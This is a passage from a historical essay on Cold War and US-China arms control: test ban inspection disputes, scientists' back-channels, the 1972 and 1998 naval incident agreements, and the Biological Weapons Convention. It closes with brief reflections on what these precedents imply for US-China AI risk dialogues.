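The formulas give similar results for large explosions and differ most for small ones, which a cheating state would find easiest to hide. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so the lower the magnitude assigned to an explosion, the more earthquakes could be mistaken for it. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The American seismologists now estimated 25,000, and the Soviet delegation's final estimate was 3,000.

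They also argued about decoupling, the theory that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton test might then escape detection. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who supported a test ban, defended the theory. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He found no sign in the official records that the American scientists had been told to emphasise disagreement, or that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough to support both readings. The Soviet scientists wanted to save the 1958 report, which their government's hopes for a treaty depended on. The Americans distrusted the Soviet government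 and wanted a wider margin of safety. Burr and Montford say the American reassessment, which had made detection seem much harder, later proved wrong.

Ideology had some influence on American demands. In early 1959 Eisenhower saw inspections partly as a way of opening Soviet society to "qualified observers." Soviet leaders who feared that inspectors would do more than look for bombs were therefore partly right.

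The diplomats still came close to agreement in the spring of 1960. They had only to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests, and they hoped to do so at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, and the summit collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

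### Sealed stations and the number three

The Americans based their request for 20 inspections a year on a sampling rule, which the American negotiator Arthur Dean (1963) described in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* as one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. The rule gave 20 inspections if the Soviet Union had 100 such tremors a year, as the Americans thought possible, and at most 12 if it had no more than 60, as Soviet scientists said.

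The Soviet government offered three inspections in August 1960 but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies," according to Time magazine. In July 1962 the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, expected Khrushchev to accept one or two inspections a year at most and probably none. He thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

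At a Pugwash conference in London that September, scientists discussed using sealed stations to reduce the need for foreign staff. Each station would hold seismometers in a tamper-proof container and record automatically, so foreigners would need to come only to install the equipment or collect the records. By November the idea had reached the Soviet government, and its deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, was talking to Dean about two or three automatic stations on Soviet territory. Dean told him that he was "highly skeptical" of the Pugwash reports because no trained American seismologist had attended the conference.

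In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting inspections in principle, and Time reported that at first glance this had all the signs of a deal. But Khrushchev meant two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy replied on 28 December that he wanted eight to ten.

Khrushchev felt deceived. In April 1963 he told Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between the two leaders, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and that the Americans had then asked for eight. The Soviet delegation in Geneva said that Dean had suggested two to four inspections to Kuznetsov in New York on 30 October 1962.

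Dean denied it, but the two American accounts of that conversation differ. Dean recalled that Kuznetsov asked whether two or three inspections would do and that he replied "emphatically no." According to the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*, William Foster, who led the American delegation in Geneva, told the conference that Dean had spoken of a small number without giving a figure. Kuznetsov's government had once proposed three, so he could easily have taken "small" to mean three. Foster acknowledged that there might have been a misunderstanding.

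If there was a misunderstanding, Soviet diplomats had the chance to correct it a week later. Dean mentioned eight to ten inspections on 7 November, and a Soviet diplomat checked the figure with Dean's colleague after the meeting. By later accounts, Wiesner had separately told a Soviet scientist that an offer of three or four might lead to a compromise near five. Khrushchev may have taken this guess as a promise.

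Informal talks may therefore have raised Khrushchev's hopes, but they probably did not prevent a treaty. The official American demand fell to seven inspections, as Brac notes in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (1984), and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, according to Burr and Montford. The Soviet side stayed at three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was in "a relatively weak position." Britain had the same worry about French inspectors between the wars, so the worry can arise between countries that are not ideological enemies.

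### What made the agreements of 1963 possible

A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors. The United States proposed such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

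The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two countries close to war, had made both leaders keener on agreements. The crisis explains the hotline well. Urgent messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, and on 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Neither had to reveal secrets or limit its weapons. The crisis explains the test ban treaty less well, because the talks on inspections failed in the months after it and Khrushchev kept refusing the limited ban.

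In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He called communism "profoundly repugnant," but said the two countries could at least "help make the world safe for diversity," which meant that neither system had to defeat the other. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Franklin Roosevelt.

Since 1956 Khrushchev had promoted "peaceful coexistence," the idea that capitalist and communist states could avoid war while they went on competing until communism won. Under this doctrine the party treated scientific conferences as a place to show the superiority of the Soviet system. The doctrine was openly ideological, yet it gave communists a reason to sign safety agreements. If communism was going to win anyway, a nuclear war would put that victory at risk, and they would lose little by waiting.

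Kennedy's speech deserves limited credit because the wish to negotiate came before the change in public language. He, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been exchanging secret messages, and he announced in the speech that they had already agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow. Kennedy also promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev may have liked the promise as much as the tone. Burr and Montford nevertheless credit the messages and the speech together with breaking the deadlock. The speech may have made it easier for Khrushchev to defend a deal to his colleagues, even if it did not create his wish for one.

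Both governments also had positional motives. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and worried especially about China. Soviet leaders did not want West Germany to get nuclear weapons. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for Kennedy in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

The Senate debate that followed shows why it mattered that the treaty left out underground tests. Senators listed treaties that the Soviet Union had broken and accused Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, answered that the treaty was "not standing upon the foundation of trust," because the United States could detect violations with its own instruments. The heads of the armed forces accepted the treaty once the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The Senate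 then approved it by 80 to 19.

Kennedy's speech had not made these senators trust the Soviet Union, but the treaty did not require them to. A ban on all tests would have depended on inspections, which the two sides could not agree on. Without such a ban, underground testing became routine and both countries kept developing new weapons.

### China's quarrel with the treaty

The Chinese government condemned the test ban treaty on 31 July 1963, before the signing, as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world." In June, Chinese leaders had sent the Soviet party a long letter attacking Khrushchev's version of peaceful coexistence. They argued that he was giving up revolution for good relations with the United States. Both governments were communist and ideologically close by most measures, yet each accused the other of betraying their shared doctrine.

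China also had a practical reason to object to the treaty, because it was developing its own bomb, which it first tested in October 1964. American officials hoped the treaty would pressure China to stop, and even considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond when Harriman hinted at this in Moscow, and said China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow during the same weeks, attacking Soviet policy on a range of issues.

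Like China, France refused to sign the test ban. It was a capitalist democracy and an American ally, but it had first tested a bomb in 1960 and wanted to continue testing. Despite their very different political systems, both countries were latecomers to nuclear weapons. This suggests that ideology influenced how Chinese leaders explained their refusal more than it influenced the decision itself.

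The split may nonetheless have closed a back-channel. The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended four of the early Pugwash conferences, but after the 1960 conference in Moscow his government sent no more scientists until 1985. Zhou kept in touch with some foreign colleagues in the meantime.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Checking underground tests became a problem again in the 1980s. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting such tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and President Ronald Reagan's administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, suspended Soviet tests in August 1985 and urged the United States to do the same.

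On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). On 9 July researchers from three American universities set up the first station near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1986) that this was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

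The scientists began with seismometers on the surface and planned to add more sensitive ones in boreholes 300 feet deep. They expected these to detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons, hundreds of times smaller than the one-kiloton tests that had divided the experts in 1959. They also studied how much the ground moved naturally and how well it carried high-frequency waves, because small explosions are easier to detect where the ground is quiet and the waves travel far. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions there to test the stations' sensitivity.

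The Soviet leadership backed the project on the day the first station was installed. In its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), the Central Committee put the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told its propaganda department to arrange an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. The party was still managing its scientists' foreign contacts, as it had in 1957, but it was now publicizing the presence of American instruments on Soviet soil.

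American officials were divided. NRDC reported "quiet encouragement" from inside the government, while Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project in public. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device for measuring the power of large explosions. The Soviets declined. Some members of Congress thought the project might show that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. In August the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests, but it dropped the measure that autumn in negotiations with the Senate.

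In 1988 the two governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The governments used the results to agree on new verification rules, which allowed the 1974 treaty to enter into force in 1990.

Amramina and Pilipenko, in a Russian history of the NRDC project, argue that the project got stalled negotiations moving, achieved what politicians could not, and showed that the accusations about the 150-kiloton limit were mistaken. The project did prove that a Soviet government would admit American instruments, which Khrushchev's government had resisted. But the Americans used CORRTEX in the 1988 experiment, and in April 1986, a month before the NRDC agreement, Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see it. His administration therefore got much of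 what it had wanted from the start. Gorbachev's wish for agreements with the United States could explain both the private project and the official one.

### How much the back-channels mattered

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who interviewed Soviet scientists and worked in Soviet archives, gives scientists a large role. His *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces their influence on several later arms agreements, including the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. He also found that after Szilard won Khrushchev over, Khrushchev overruled his foreign ministry, which preferred openly pro-communist peace groups to Pugwash. Emanuel Adler (1992) put more weight on ideas, arguing that American specialists first worked out how rivals could make a nuclear balance safer by agreement, then passed the idea to Soviet colleagues through contacts such as Pugwash.

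Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) are more cautious in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may have influenced policy directly. Many of the relevant documents are still secret, and informal conversations are hard to trace.

Some critics regard the Western scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The party's instructions show that it hoped to use them that way, but Topchiev also passed unwelcome American ideas to his leaders. Scientists could be deceived, as some Americans later were about a Soviet anthrax outbreak. Rubinson's criticism is that scientists on both sides helped preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and make a complete test ban impossible. The quarrel of 1959 partly supports his view, although American generals and senators would have opposed a complete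 ban anyway.

Carola Sachse raises the possibility that a Pugwash conference planned for Moscow in April 1960 might have helped the test ban talks if it had gone ahead then, when the diplomats were close to an agreement. The organisers postponed it until November, mainly because of the American presidential election. But the scientists could not have stopped the U-2 flight of 1 May, and neither they nor the diplomats had yet found a number of inspections that both governments would accept.

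## Incidents at sea: an agreement with Moscow and one with Beijing

The test ban talks stalled over what foreign inspectors might see. In the same years, American and Soviet ships and aircraft kept manoeuvring so close together that a collision might have started a fight, a danger unrelated to inspection. The two sides agreed on rules to prevent this in 1972, and the United States and China signed an agreement about the same danger in 1998. Leaders routinely described the Soviet rivalry as a struggle between political systems, but for years after 1998 they seldom spoke of US-China relations that way. If ideological language makes safety agreements harder to reach, the agreement with China should have been the stronger of the two.

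### Close approaches in the 1960s

In the first fifteen years after the Second World War, most of the dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened in the air. American aircraft gathered photographs and electronic signals along the edge of the Soviet Union, and for a time inside its airspace. The United States lost more than 200 airmen in such incidents, by one account given in Redden and Saunders's *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (2012), a US National Defense University study. The Soviet navy was then a coastal force. During the 1960s it sent more ships far from home, including intelligence ships that watched the American fleet, and the encounters moved to the sea.

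One of the best documented incidents took place in the Sea of Japan on 10 May 1967, when a Soviet destroyer repeatedly closed on the American destroyer *Walker*. An observer counted fourteen approaches within 100 yards, two of them within fifty feet, according to the Naval Historical Foundation. Shortly after eleven in the morning, the Soviet ship was about 35 feet from *Walker*'s starboard side and still closing. The officer of the deck, John Gawne, told the crew over the public address system to stand by for a collision and sounded the alarm. The ships then collided.

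Streifer and Sabitov (2020) explain in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* that the Soviet ship was the *Veskii*, which American writers had long misidentified as the *Besslednyi*. The mistake came to light in 2005, when the *Veskii*'s former commander described the incident in a Vladivostok newspaper.

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet government at first refused. Incidents became less common from late 1968 through 1969, then increased in 1970, when the Soviet navy held its Okean 70 exercise with more than 200 vessels. Later that year, a Soviet destroyer fared worse in a confrontation with the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*, after which Moscow finally responded to the Americans, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), and accepted talks in November 1970.

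Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason. An air incident usually involved a few aircraft under the constant direction of ground controllers. At sea, whole groups of warships could be close together, and a clash between two might draw in the rest before Washington or Moscow could intervene. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the talks that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity or skill to handle such encounters.

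### The rules of 1972

Naval officers did most of the negotiating for the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in two nine-day sessions. John Warner, the American secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Brezhnev in Moscow.

Under the agreement, ships must stay well clear of each other to avoid any risk of collision, must not hinder the movements of the other side's formations, and must avoid manoeuvring in areas of heavy traffic. The navies accepted that they would spy on each other, but the agreement limits how closely they can do it. A ship watching the other navy has to keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance," according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In naval usage, to embarrass a ship is to restrict its freedom to manoeuvre.

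Ships operating near each other must use recognised international signals to show what they are doing. The two navies also used special signals, for example to announce that a ship was towing survey equipment. Ships must warn the other side's vessels when submarines are exercising nearby. The agreement has no rules for how submerged submarines should behave towards each other, which spared both navies from discussing their most secret operations.

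Neither side may simulate an attack on the other's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. Aircraft commanders must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

Each government must normally give three to five days' notice of any activity that might endanger ships or aircraft. When an incident occurs, the governments exchange information through the naval attachés at their embassies, so a complaint goes from one navy to the other without first becoming a diplomatic dispute. Delegations also meet once a year to review how the agreement is working.

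The agreement does not limit the number of ships or weapons either side may have. It does not require inspectors, because the crew of a ship that the other side endangers can see the breach and often photograph it. But it does depend on captains to restrain themselves, as a paper for the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) points out. A government can detect a violation but can punish it only by complaining or retaliating.

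### Did incidents become less common?

John Lehman, the secretary of the navy under Reagan, said in 1985 that incidents had become much rarer since the 1972 agreement with Moscow, according to FAS. Historians of the agreement also describe a sharp fall in the number and severity of incidents after 1972.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the agreement caused. Incidents also dropped temporarily in 1968 and 1969, before the agreement, so a comparison that starts from the busy year of 1970 would credit the agreement with some of the normal variation. The agreement may also have led officers to report close passes that they might earlier have ignored, because they now had rules to cite and an annual meeting at which to cite them. The true fall would then be larger than the records suggest. But delegations that wanted good relations may have dropped minor cases.

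Lehman's 1983 remarks on particular practices are better evidence than his overall judgement. He said that when a type of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting, "and those practices stopped." The US Navy also changed its procedures after the Soviet side complained about how American fighters approached Soviet bombers. These changes are hard to attribute to a general improvement in relations, because they followed specific complaints and relations in 1983 were very bad.

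### Afghanistan and the early 1980s

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following spring the US Navy sent a landing ship, the USS *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the Americans said Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April 1980, and that two more incidents followed that month. The annual review was due to begin in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already thought of delaying it or moving it to a neutral city because of the invasion, and now Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it.

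A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. He warned that the Soviet government might claim that the United States had breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. He added that the annual review existed so that each side could seek redress for violations, and the Americans now had violations to complain about. His argument prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow.

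The Americans showed their disapproval of the invasion of Afghanistan by declining lavish social events outside Moscow. This annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Reagan administration also kept social events modest. In 1979 the visiting Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport, but in 1981 it saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. The talks themselves remained cordial from 1981 to 1983, though Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983.

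The American government thus found a way to express hostility without putting the agreement at risk. Ideological language had become much harsher since 1972, while the navies still operated close together worldwide. If harsh language were enough to stop such cooperation, the reviews should have lapsed in these years.

The agreement also outlasted the Soviet Union. Other NATO members made similar agreements with Moscow, and Turkey signed one with Russia as late as 2004, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Russian aircraft made low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in April 2016, but Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) treats such episodes as rare lapses in a 44-year record. Winkler expected no celebrations of the fiftieth anniversary in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine, though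 he noted that the negotiators had designed the agreement for such times.

### Why it lasted

Explanations of the agreement's survival often start with the two navies. Both were professional, and their officers knew the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions and disliked losing ships to reckless seamanship. The agreement may also have raised the Soviet navy's standing at home, since no other branch of the Soviet military had such contact with its American counterpart, and a formal relationship with the US Navy implied that the two were equals.

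Low publicity also helped. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed of the negotiations to their practical character and to naval staffs keeping them "out of the political limelight." Politicians who never mention an agreement do not have to reconcile it with their own speeches. During the test ban talks, by contrast, senators and newspapers followed every change in the number of inspections.

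The most persuasive explanation is that the two navies were in similar positions. By 1970 each was spying on the other in much the same way, and each had ships that the other could harass. Redden and Saunders argue that this gave both an interest in behaving safely so that the spying could continue. Moscow also had a growing merchant fleet to protect.

The agreement also did not require the two sides to settle their legal claims over coastal waters. It applied on and over the high seas, where neither disputed the other's right to sail. This mattered in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, which had entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. Relations were far warmer than in 1983, and the navies still met annually. But the rules that had worked during years of ideological hostility gave little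 protection where the two sides disagreed about whose rules applied.

### An agreement to consult

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing on 19 January 1998. It provides for annual meetings of two to three days, working groups of experts, and special meetings when both sides want them (The World and Japan Database, *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, 1998). The text suggests search and rescue, communication between ships and avoiding accidents as topics, but contains no rules for ships or aircraft.

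| | 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union | 1998 agreement with China |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for ships and aircraft | Detailed | None |
| After an incident | Information passes between naval attachés | Special meeting, if both sides agree |
| Annual meeting | Reviews compliance with the rules | Discusses an agenda that both sides must accept |
| Legal setting | High seas | Activities "in accordance with international law" |

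Two of these differences later caused trouble. Both delegations must accept the agenda, so either can keep an awkward subject off it. The consultations are also meant to promote common understanding of what each side's forces do "when operating in accordance with international law," but the two governments disagree about whether some American operations near China are lawful.

The preamble also states that consultations will "strengthen the bonds of friendship" between the two peoples, which nobody had expected the 1972 rules to do. If an agreement rests on friendship, suspending it is a natural way to show displeasure.

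Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the MMCA little more than an agreement "to talk about talking." Redden and Saunders find it vaguer than the 1972 agreement. They report that the Americans hoped to develop procedures for avoiding collisions, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military issues.

### The EP-3 and the *Impeccable*

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese J-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. Redden and Saunders blame the Chinese pilot's manoeuvres, while the Chinese government blamed the American aircraft. According to Redden and Saunders, the two countries suspended military contacts for more than a year, although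 the annual maritime meeting took place in Shanghai in April 2002. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) described the atmosphere as "professional and cooperative." That September the two countries had another confrontation, over the American survey ship *Bowditch*.

In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship, about 75 miles south of Hainan. A crewman on a Chinese trawler used a grappling hook, apparently to try to snag the cable of the listening equipment the ship was towing. Many of the Chinese vessels in such incidents belonged to fisheries or other civilian agencies, so rules that bound only the two navies would not have covered them.

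Both incidents took place in China's exclusive economic zone. Such a zone can extend 200 nautical miles from a country's coast, while territorial waters extend only 12. The coastal state has special rights over fish, oil and other resources in the zone. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign military ships and aircraft may operate there freely. The Chinese government regards American surveillance there as a security threat that it has a right to limit, and many Chinese people see it as a continuation of the foreign intrusions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

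Redden and Saunders conclude that a lack of rules was not the problem. Both countries had accepted the international regulations for preventing collisions between ships. No agreed code covered encounters between military aircraft, but air forces had long flown with due regard for each other's safety. Chinese pilots appeared to follow this practice in most interceptions of American aircraft. Sometimes, though, Chinese crews deliberately took risks to make American surveillance more dangerous and so discourage it. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure a "threat that leaves something to chance." A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about the safety of its people, "but we care about national security more."

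### Why equal navies agree more easily

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why unequal navies may find it hard to agree. Suppose that each surveillance mission the other side harasses costs the country running it an amount *c*, and that the harassment is worth *b* to the country doing it. If both stop, a country that runs *n* missions a year saves *cn* and gives up *bm*, where *m* is the number of its rival's missions. It gains from mutual restraint when

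c/b > m/n

If the two countries run equal numbers of missions, each gains from the bargain as long as the harm to the victim of harassment, *c*, is greater than the benefit to the harasser, *b*. If instead the United States runs 100 missions near China each year and China runs 10 near American forces, the United States gains if *c* is more than a tenth of *b*, but China gains only if *c* is more than ten times *b*. When *c* falls between those two values, China would refuse a bargain that the United States wanted, even if neither government cared about the other's political system.

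This fits the Soviet record. Moscow turned down the American proposal in 1968 and accepted it in 1970, as its navy's missions were becoming more like those of the American navy. Redden and Saunders thought the Chinese navy of 2012 resembled the Soviet navy of the early 1960s, and that Chinese interests might change over the next 10 to 15 years as the navy grew.

Language can affect *b*. If a government tells its public that each American flight insults the nation, an officer who drives one away wins approval for himself and his service. Redden and Saunders found that framing the issue as a matter of sovereignty gave the Chinese military a privileged place in the policy debate and made compromise harder. This framing concerned control of nearby waters and past humiliation, and had little to do with communism or democracy.

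### Rules without obligations

In 2014 the United States and China went further than they had in 1998 by agreeing to two non-binding memoranda, one on rules of behaviour for encounters in the air and at sea and the other on notifying each other of major military activities. An annex to the second covers crises and provides for a defence telephone link, and officials are meant to review each year's calls, according to the USC US-China Institute. War on the Rocks notes that these agreements followed tension over the American indictment of Chinese hackers, and that the two sides set up a Crisis Communications Working Group in 2020, after they quarrelled over COVID-19 and the United States closed a Chinese consulate.

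Agreements made in bad times did not keep the channels open in later bad times. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found in August that Beijing was reluctant to reopen crisis communications. Beijing cut military channels in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to Torre News' *US and China to reopen military hotlines* (2025). Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese officials blamed American sanctions for their refusal to resume talks, and that one of their complaints concerned Li Shangfu, a former defence minister.

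The United States had also suspended contacts, in 1989, after the Chinese government killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. That suspension comes closest to an ideological break, since it was a response to how the Chinese government treated its own citizens. Later suspensions mostly followed disputes over Taiwan, surveillance or sanctions, and NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 also damaged contacts.

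By September 2024 defence officials were meeting again in Beijing, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024), and the MMCA talks took place in Shanghai in April 2025. But Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, wrote in October 2025 that the Chinese side had resisted codifying "even basic rules of the road," as the military magazine The Watch reported. The 2014 memorandum does contain such rules, so he was probably complaining about the lack of binding ones.

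The language then became friendlier. In November 2025 the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced that the two countries would set up direct military channels and said relations had "never been better," according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. On 26 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides said they would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them. The signing would take place "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement, which also covered the AI incident channel, as light on details.

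Progress was slower than that phrase implied, although the presidents' warm words had restored the meetings between the two sides. The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November the two sides were still negotiating the memorandum, and divisions within the American administration were slowing the work, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by Tserkovny (2026) in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*. A few days later the two militaries held their annual MMCA session in Shanghai and reviewed how they had carried out the 2014 rules of behaviour, as China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026)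 reported.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the MMCA as a precedent for regular, narrowly focused meetings on AI risks. They are right that the MMCA has survived for 28 years, and its low ambitions probably helped. But Beijing has withheld military contact during the disputes in which a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. An AI dialogue with the same design might last just as long and still be unavailable when it was needed.

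### Ideology, territory or unequal navies

A simple comparison of the two agreements suggests that ideological rivalry does not prevent safety agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union each openly wanted its own system to prevail, but they made detailed rules and kept reviewing them through a very hostile period. Redden and Saunders could still write in 2012 that the United States and China were not engaged in a global ideological competition, yet the two countries had only an agreement to consult. Most of the trouble between them comes from disputes over Taiwan and waters near China, which points to competition for territory and waters as a greater obstacle than ideology.

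The difference between the navies is a competing explanation. Raul Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, opposes copying the 1972 agreement partly because the Soviet navy operated around the world and China's was not comparable, according to UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. If this explanation is right, the Soviet navy should also have resisted rules when it was weaker, and in the 1960s it did. The Chinese case combined a territorial dispute with an unequal balance at sea, so comparing it with the Soviet case cannot show which mattered more.

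Comparisons within the Soviet case help a little. The 1988 bumping happened between navies that had long been roughly matched, which suggests that a dispute over coastal waters can make good rules fail on its own. The 1968 refusal involved no such dispute on the high seas, so inequality between the navies may also be enough to prevent cooperation. The navies made their agreement during détente, and warmer relations were one of the reasons for it. The reviews of 1980 to 1983 show only that hostile language did not end an existing agreement. The two governments might have struggled to negotiate the same rules from scratch in 1983.

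Pedrozo also objects that the 1972 agreement is a Cold War instrument and that defining US-China relations in those terms would harm both countries. Chinese officials likewise call American surveillance a relic of Cold War thinking, and insist that good political relations must come before agreement on difficult military questions. Reluctance to describe a rival as an enemy can therefore hinder safety rules. The American and Soviet navies expected their governments to remain adversaries and wrote rules for that situation. An agreement between governments that describe themselves as partners is easier to suspend when relations worsen.

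The 1972 rules were also easier to accept than most AI agreements would be, because a captain can see when a foreign destroyer comes within fifty feet. Neither government can tell from outside whether the other has trained a dangerous model or hidden a laboratory accident, so an agreement about those things would need either inspection or much more trust than the two navies needed.

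## The Biological Weapons Convention: an agreement without verification

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans germ weapons altogether, six weeks before they agreed on rules for their navies on the high seas. Both agreements came out of détente, but a breach of the BWC, unlike a breach of the naval rules, happens out of sight in a laboratory, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect. The Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale and hid this for about twenty years, even under Gorbachev, when relations with the United States were far warmer. This history is a reason not to assume that milder language between rivals makes them safer.

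### Why the convention has no inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of germ weapons in war but not their possession. In July 1969 Britain proposed a ban on making and keeping them, and that November Nixon ended the American offensive programme. The Soviet government wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, when it offered a draft on biological weapons and toxins alone. By August the American and Soviet delegations had submitted identical texts, according to the State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*.

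Article I forbids the parties to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose because vaccine and weapons laboratories need many of the same organisms and much of the same equipment. An inspector who found anthrax would still have to determine what it was for.

British ministers thought this kind of checking was hopeless. George Thomson told Parliament that inspections would be too intrusive for many states to accept and would still not guarantee against secret production (Hansard, *Geneva Disarmament Committee draft treaty*, 1969). Kissinger made the same argument to Nixon in 1971 in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, adding that inspections would be intrusive "to us as well as to the USSR." He also thought the weapons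 were of doubtful use. The United States had already given them up, so a treaty that bound other countries seemed to require no further concessions from it. All the American agencies accepted a complaints procedure as good enough.

In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told a congressional committee that American and Soviet negotiators removed inspections from the British draft. But Thomson and Kissinger both wrote at the time that the draft did not provide for inspections.

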